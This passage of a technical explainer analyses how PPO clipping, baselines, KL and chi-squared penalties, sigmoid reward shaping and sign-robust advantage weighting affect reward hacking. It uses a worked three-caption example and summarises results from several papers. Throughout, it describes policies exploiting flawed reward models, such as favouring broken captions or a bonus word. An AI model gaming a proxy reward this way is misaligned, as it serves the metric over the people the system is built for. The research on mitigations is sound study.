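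The baseline now affects the average update, because it determines which outputs have positive advantages. Suppose the program sampled captions A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a few updates have changed these to 0.5, 0.37 and 0.13, so C's ratio is 1.3. With a baseline of 0.82, C's advantage is positive, so clipping removes its contribution and its logit rises by only 0.004 on average. With a baseline of 1.3, every advantage is negative, clipping affects none of the captions, and C's logit rises by 0.047, the same as without clipping.

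Clipping can change the path of training a lot without moving its stationary points. Gao, Shi and colleagues prove that these points stay the same if the steps are small enough. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each batch, so clipping doesn't affect the first update, which is zero on average only where the unclipped update would be. In their small simulations with exact averages, clipping affected more than half of the samples early on, but every run reached the same endpoint as it did without clipping.

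Reusing a finite batch had a small effect of its own. With 256 sampled outputs per batch, using each batch four times shifted the final probabilities by up to 0.025 in total, and using it eight times shifted them by up to 0.074. The shift favoured policies that concentrate on fewer answers, and the later passes partly fitted noise in the batch. Bereket and Leskovec also repeated their synthetic test with ten updates per batch, once with ordinary clipping limits and once with much tighter ones. GRPO's calibration error stayed at 0.239, and the errors of the other methods stayed below 0.01.

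Clipping, normalisation and critics all use proxy rewards and the model's own probabilities. By the two-worlds argument, they therefore treat caption C the same way whether the designers want finished captions for a website or unfinished ones for a writing tool. With a baseline of 0.82, clipping slows the learning of C, which protects the website for a while but delays the best caption for the writing tool. Dividing by the standard deviation in groups of two strengthens C relative to A, which helps the writing tool and harms the website.

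## Methods that change the target, and what they assume

Counting the end marker repaired CIDEr-D because the researchers had identified the metric's flaw. Developers would often like a more general change to the training program that makes any imperfect reward safer to maximise. Several such methods resemble baselines because they subtract something from the reward or rescale the advantage, but they change which policy is optimal under the training objective. This helps only if the method adds correct information about the intended quality that the proxy reward lacks.

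### The KL penalty

The most common method is to keep a copy of the starting model π₀ and subtract

β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

from the reward of each output, where β sets the strength. An output that has become twice as probable loses 0.69β. Since this amount depends on the output, it is not a baseline. On average, training now maximises E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀).

*Reinforcement learning* with this penalty has an exact solution for each input, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives roughly as follows.

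1. Define π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z(x).
3. Substituting this for r turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*).
4. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*.

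A real network may be unable to match π\* exactly. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) notes that the identity in line 3 holds for any set of policies, so the best policy in the set is the one with the smallest KL divergence from π\*.

A baseline still makes no difference. Subtracting b(x) from every reward multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(−b(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

For the three captions, the solution is easy to compute.

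| β | A, complete | B, vague | C, broken | Proxy reward | Intended quality, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.720 |
| 1 | 58% | 28% | 14% | 0.89 | 0.747 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 18% | 19% | 0.95 | 0.758 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 4% | 34% | 1.05 | 0.709 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.2% | 60% | 1.12 | 0.523 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.20 | 0.200 |

A moderate penalty improves the captions, but only because the model writes B less often. The ratio of C to A is 0.2 × exp(0.2/β), so C becomes more likely relative to A at every β. The penalty also doesn't change C's first update, because the penalty's gradient is zero while the policy equals the starting model. The average update for C's logit is still +0.038.

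A developer can't tell from the proxy column that 0.5 is a better setting for β than 0.2, so choosing β requires some measure of intended quality. For the writing tool, where C is the best caption, the right choice would be no penalty.

The penalty also does worse here than stopping early. Ordinary training with exact gradients passed through a policy with a quality of about 0.86, while no value of β gives more than about 0.76. The ordinary gradient is slow to raise a rare caption like C, but the formula for π\* does not hold C back in this way. (π\* is the policy that the exact natural gradient reaches at a training time of 1/β.)

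The KL penalty depends on the score being reliable near the starting model, and one very large error is enough to violate that assumption. Suppose the starting model writes some useless output once in a million times, and the reward overstates its quality by 1,000. Raising that output's probability to 1% adds only 0.08 nats of KL and raises the average reward by 10, although the other 99% of the model's outputs are as good as before.

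*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can happen without limit when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not rare enough. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The paper also finds that when the error is light-tailed, as it appeared to be in the reward models measured, loosening the penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily useful. The light-tailed result must depend on further conditions, though, because the largest error in the three-caption example is 1 and quality still falls to 0.2 as β shrinks.

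### Measuring the proxy where the model starts

*Correlated Proxies* requires a proxy to have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over a base policy's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as the case where a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

If the starting model is the base policy, the table's policy at β = 0.2 counts as reward hacking because its 0.709 is just below the starting model's 0.720. The policy at β = 0.5 does not, although it writes nearly twice as many broken captions as the starting model. The definition is based on the overall result, so a policy can exploit the metric without counting as reward hacking.

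The paper recommends replacing the KL divergence with the χ² divergence,

χ²(π‖π₀) = E[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1],

where the average is over outputs from the trained policy. The difference matters most for outputs that the starting model hardly ever writes. An output that has become 100 times as probable contributes log 100, or 4.6, to the KL average, but 99 to the χ² average.

The reason for choosing χ² is a guarantee. Let σ_r and σ_u be the standard deviations of the proxy reward and the intended quality over the starting model's outputs. Then for any policy that writes only outputs the starting model could write,

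(gain in quality)/σ_u ≥ (1/ρ) [(gain in proxy reward)/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

If the right-hand side is positive, quality must have improved. A developer makes it as large as possible by maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_r √(1 − ρ²). The penalty weight λ shrinks as the correlation ρ strengthens, and reaches zero when the correlation is perfect. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

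For the website captions, σ_r is 0.268 and ρ is 0.43, so λ is about 0.24. The best policy under this penalty writes A 78% of the time, C 22% and B never. Quality is guaranteed to rise by about 0.055 and actually rises by 0.10, from 0.72 to 0.82. Every KL penalty does worse on this example.

For the writing tool, ρ is 1 and λ is 0, so the same rule leads to always writing C, which is correct. The method can treat the two purposes differently because ρ provides information about intended quality that is missing from the proxy reward. Someone has to obtain ρ, for instance by rating a sample of the starting model's captions.

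The earlier alternative values (0.48 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.2 for C) give about the same ρ as the website's, so the method would choose almost the same policy. Average quality would rise, as guaranteed, from 0.56 to 0.64, but always writing C would give 1.2.

In the paper's language model experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, with each method at its best penalty strength.

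| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Having a penalty mattered far more than which divergence it used. χ² outperformed KL by less than the spread between KL runs. The researchers avoided training directly on the large reward model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

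In tasks with many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. In a simulation of insulin dosing, small changes to each dose together pushed glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the choice of dose left the true reward no better than the base policy's. Penalising changes in how often the policy reached each situation, and what it did there, worked much better. The two penalties are equivalent for a single answer to a prompt, but according to the paper, they will probably differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

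### Subtraction inside a bounded function

Contrastive rewards subtract the scores of reference responses from the reward, which makes them a baseline. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the same subtraction but then apply a sigmoid:

r_new = sigmoid(r − r_ref), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at zero, so an output that already scores far above the reference gains little from scoring higher. By default, Fu and colleagues average the sigmoid's value over ten reference responses from the starting model.

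Subtracting a number inside the sigmoid changes the target because it changes the gaps between the outputs' rewards. Subtracting it from sigmoid(r) instead would lower every reward by the same amount and leave the target unchanged. To show the effect of subtracting inside the sigmoid, we can multiply the three captions' scores by ten, to 10, 5 and 12, and add a KL penalty with β = 0.2.

| Reference caption | New reward of A | B | C | How often the best policy writes C | Quality, website |
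|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, score 10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 56% | 0.54 |
| B, score 5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 16% | 0.84 |

When B is the reference, A and C both lie on the flat part of the sigmoid, so C's two-point lead over A adds almost nothing to its reward. When A is the reference, the same lead adds 0.38. However, the sigmoid never changes the order of the scores, so with no KL penalty and only this image to caption, the policy with the highest expected reward would still always choose C.

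A prompt-level error that a baseline would remove can do harm when the reward passes through a nonlinear function. Reward models trained on comparisons between answers determine only the differences between scores for one prompt, so each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that any nonlinear transformation is sensitive to this constant. Subtracting a reference score for the same prompt before the transformation removes the constant.

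Fu and colleagues assume that very high scores carry little information about quality, and they have some evidence for this. Using another language model, DeepSeek-V3, as a judge, they found that the sigmoid score tracked how often the judge preferred the new response, but only up to a score of about 0.8.

They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared its answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions. The win rates below adjust for answer length, and 50% means no change.

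| Reward given to PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Minus the running mean, divided by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid, centred on reference scores | 70.8% |

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation did not prevent the collapse. But rescaling to a range of 0 to 1, which is also just a subtraction and a division, did nearly as well as the sigmoid. Smaller rewards give the KL penalty more relative weight, which may explain a good part of both results. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of ordinary PPO, though they did not compare the sigmoid with a separately tuned penalty on this benchmark.

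They also say the sigmoid reduces variance, and prove that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their PPO setting of γ = 0.999, this bound is a million, which is too loose to explain much. More importantly, the sigmoid changes the target as it lowers the variance, whereas a baseline leaves the target unchanged.

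The benefits were smaller in other settings. Under GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the original score and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B did slightly better without the sigmoid, 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid mainly helps by making PPO's critic easier to train, and GRPO has no critic. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may also undo some of the flattening, because it enlarges small gaps. Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid has little effect on a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer during training, which makes it easier to stop in time.

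Two authors compared 200 of the sigmoid-trained model's answers with reference answers and preferred the model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time. This supports the automated judge's figure of 68.5%, but they did not rate answers from ordinary PPO.

### Trusting only robust advantages

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look inside the reward model for unreliable scores. They propose that exploitation often begins when an advantage has the wrong sign, so that training makes a bad answer more likely. Their method gives an advantage less weight if a small change to the reward model could flip its sign.

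A typical reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers h, called features, and then computes the score as w·h plus a constant, where w is a list of learned weights. For answer j in a group with average features h̄:

1. Subtracting the group's mean score gives the advantage A_j = w·(h_j − h̄).
2. Changing w by δ changes A_j by δ·(h_j − h̄), which is at most |δ| |h_j − h̄|.
3. The smallest change to w that can bring A_j to zero therefore has length Δ_j = |A_j| / |h_j − h̄|.

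Ono and colleagues call Δ_j the certified sign-preservation radius, because no smaller change to w can flip the advantage's sign. They multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. An advantage barely changes if Δ_j is much larger than ε, and it shrinks by half if Δ_j = 2ε. If Δ_j is below ε, the factor is negative, so training pushes that answer in the opposite direction. They set ε separately for each batch so that a chosen fraction of the batch's answers, between 10% and 50%, have Δ_j below ε.

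The factor depends on the sampled answer, so the baseline proof does not apply. The calculation uses only the reward model and the answers, without any new human ratings.

The researchers compared their method with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. As the gold judge, they used a stronger reward model, or GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger policies. The table shows how often the judge preferred a model's output to a reference text, over three seeds.

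| Task and policy | Starting model | Dr. GRPO | Sign-robust weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0 ± 5.4% | 60.0 ± 2.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9 ± 3.1% | 66.0 ± 1.9% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6 ± 6.5% | 72.0 ± 4.2% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9 ± 2.3% | 91.2 ± 0.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9 ± 5.1% | 48.6 ± 2.1% |
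| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3 ± 4.0% | 50.8 ± 3.4% |

The gain for Pythia 1B is large, and an independent judge, Gemma-3-27B, ranked the methods in the same order. Much of the gain comes from avoiding a late collapse. At its best point during training, Dr. GRPO reached 55.8%, compared with 62.1% for the new method.

On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, none of the six settings of sign-robust weighting beat Dr. GRPO, and a rival method that keeps the policy close to behaviour the starting model supports reached 78.3%. Sign-robust weighting also lost with Pythia 1B when the reward model had trained for 20 epochs on preference data. Dr. GRPO won 64.1% of comparisons, and the best setting of sign-robust weighting won 56.1%. All six settings had kept the reward model more accurate on average during training, so higher accuracy did not guarantee better summaries. These were single runs with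 an overfitted reward model. With a very weak KL penalty of 0.001, both methods collapsed.

Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold judge's win rate on the evaluation prompts, so the tuning used information about quality even though the weighting rule does not.

### An error the reward model holds confidently

The weighting rule assumes that wrong advantages tend to be fragile. Since A_j is w·(h_j − h̄), the radius Δ_j equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and h_j − h̄. An answer gets the largest possible radius if it differs from the rest of its group only in what the reward model rewards, and an exploit can be such an answer.

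We can return to the earlier group of ten captions (five A, four B and one C) and give the reward model two features. The first determines the score, and the second has a weight of zero. Relative to the group mean, the first feature is +0.18 for A, −0.32 for B and +0.38 for C, which are their usual advantages. We can try two sets of values for the second feature, with ε set at the 40% point of the batch, the best setting for Pythia 1B.

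| | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-reward baseline only | +0.090 | −0.128 | +0.038 |
| Sign-robust, second feature +0.4, −0.5, 0 | +0.004 | −0.027 | +0.023 |
| Sign-robust, second feature −0.22, −0.22, +2 | +0.060 | +0.018 | −0.078 |

In the second row, C differs from the group only in the feature that the reward model rewards. C has the largest radius, so it keeps 59% of its advantage, while A, the good caption, keeps none. With the baseline alone, C's logit rose less than half as fast as A's, but now it rises almost six times as fast. In the third row, C is also very unusual in the ignored feature, so the method suppresses it strongly, which the website needs but the writing tool does not.

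Ono and colleagues illustrate their method with a small bandit whose exploits are outliers in feature space, as in the third row. Their measurements on real summaries are less encouraging about correcting confident errors. Distance from the group's average features varied little between answers, so the weights depended mostly on the size of the advantage, and the method gave less weight to answers with small advantages. Weighting by the size of the advantage alone still reached 54.3% with Pythia 1B, against 60.0% for the full method. Many of the wrong signs in that experiment may well have been on answers with advantages near zero. A large, consistent error would keep most of its influence.

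The forum post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* instead treats unusually high advantages as suspicious. Its method makes the model's most probable next word less likely if that word's advantage is disproportionately high. The test used GPT-2-small and a reward for positive sentiment with a deliberate flaw, a large bonus for the word "Nietzsche". Across 50 models trained with each method, the word appeared in 85% of texts from ordinary training and 26% from the new method. Excluding the bonus, the two groups' sentiment scores were not significantly different, so the new method reduced exploitation without measurably improving sentiment. The flaw was the kind the method was designed to catch, and the method would also penalise an answer that deserved its high score.
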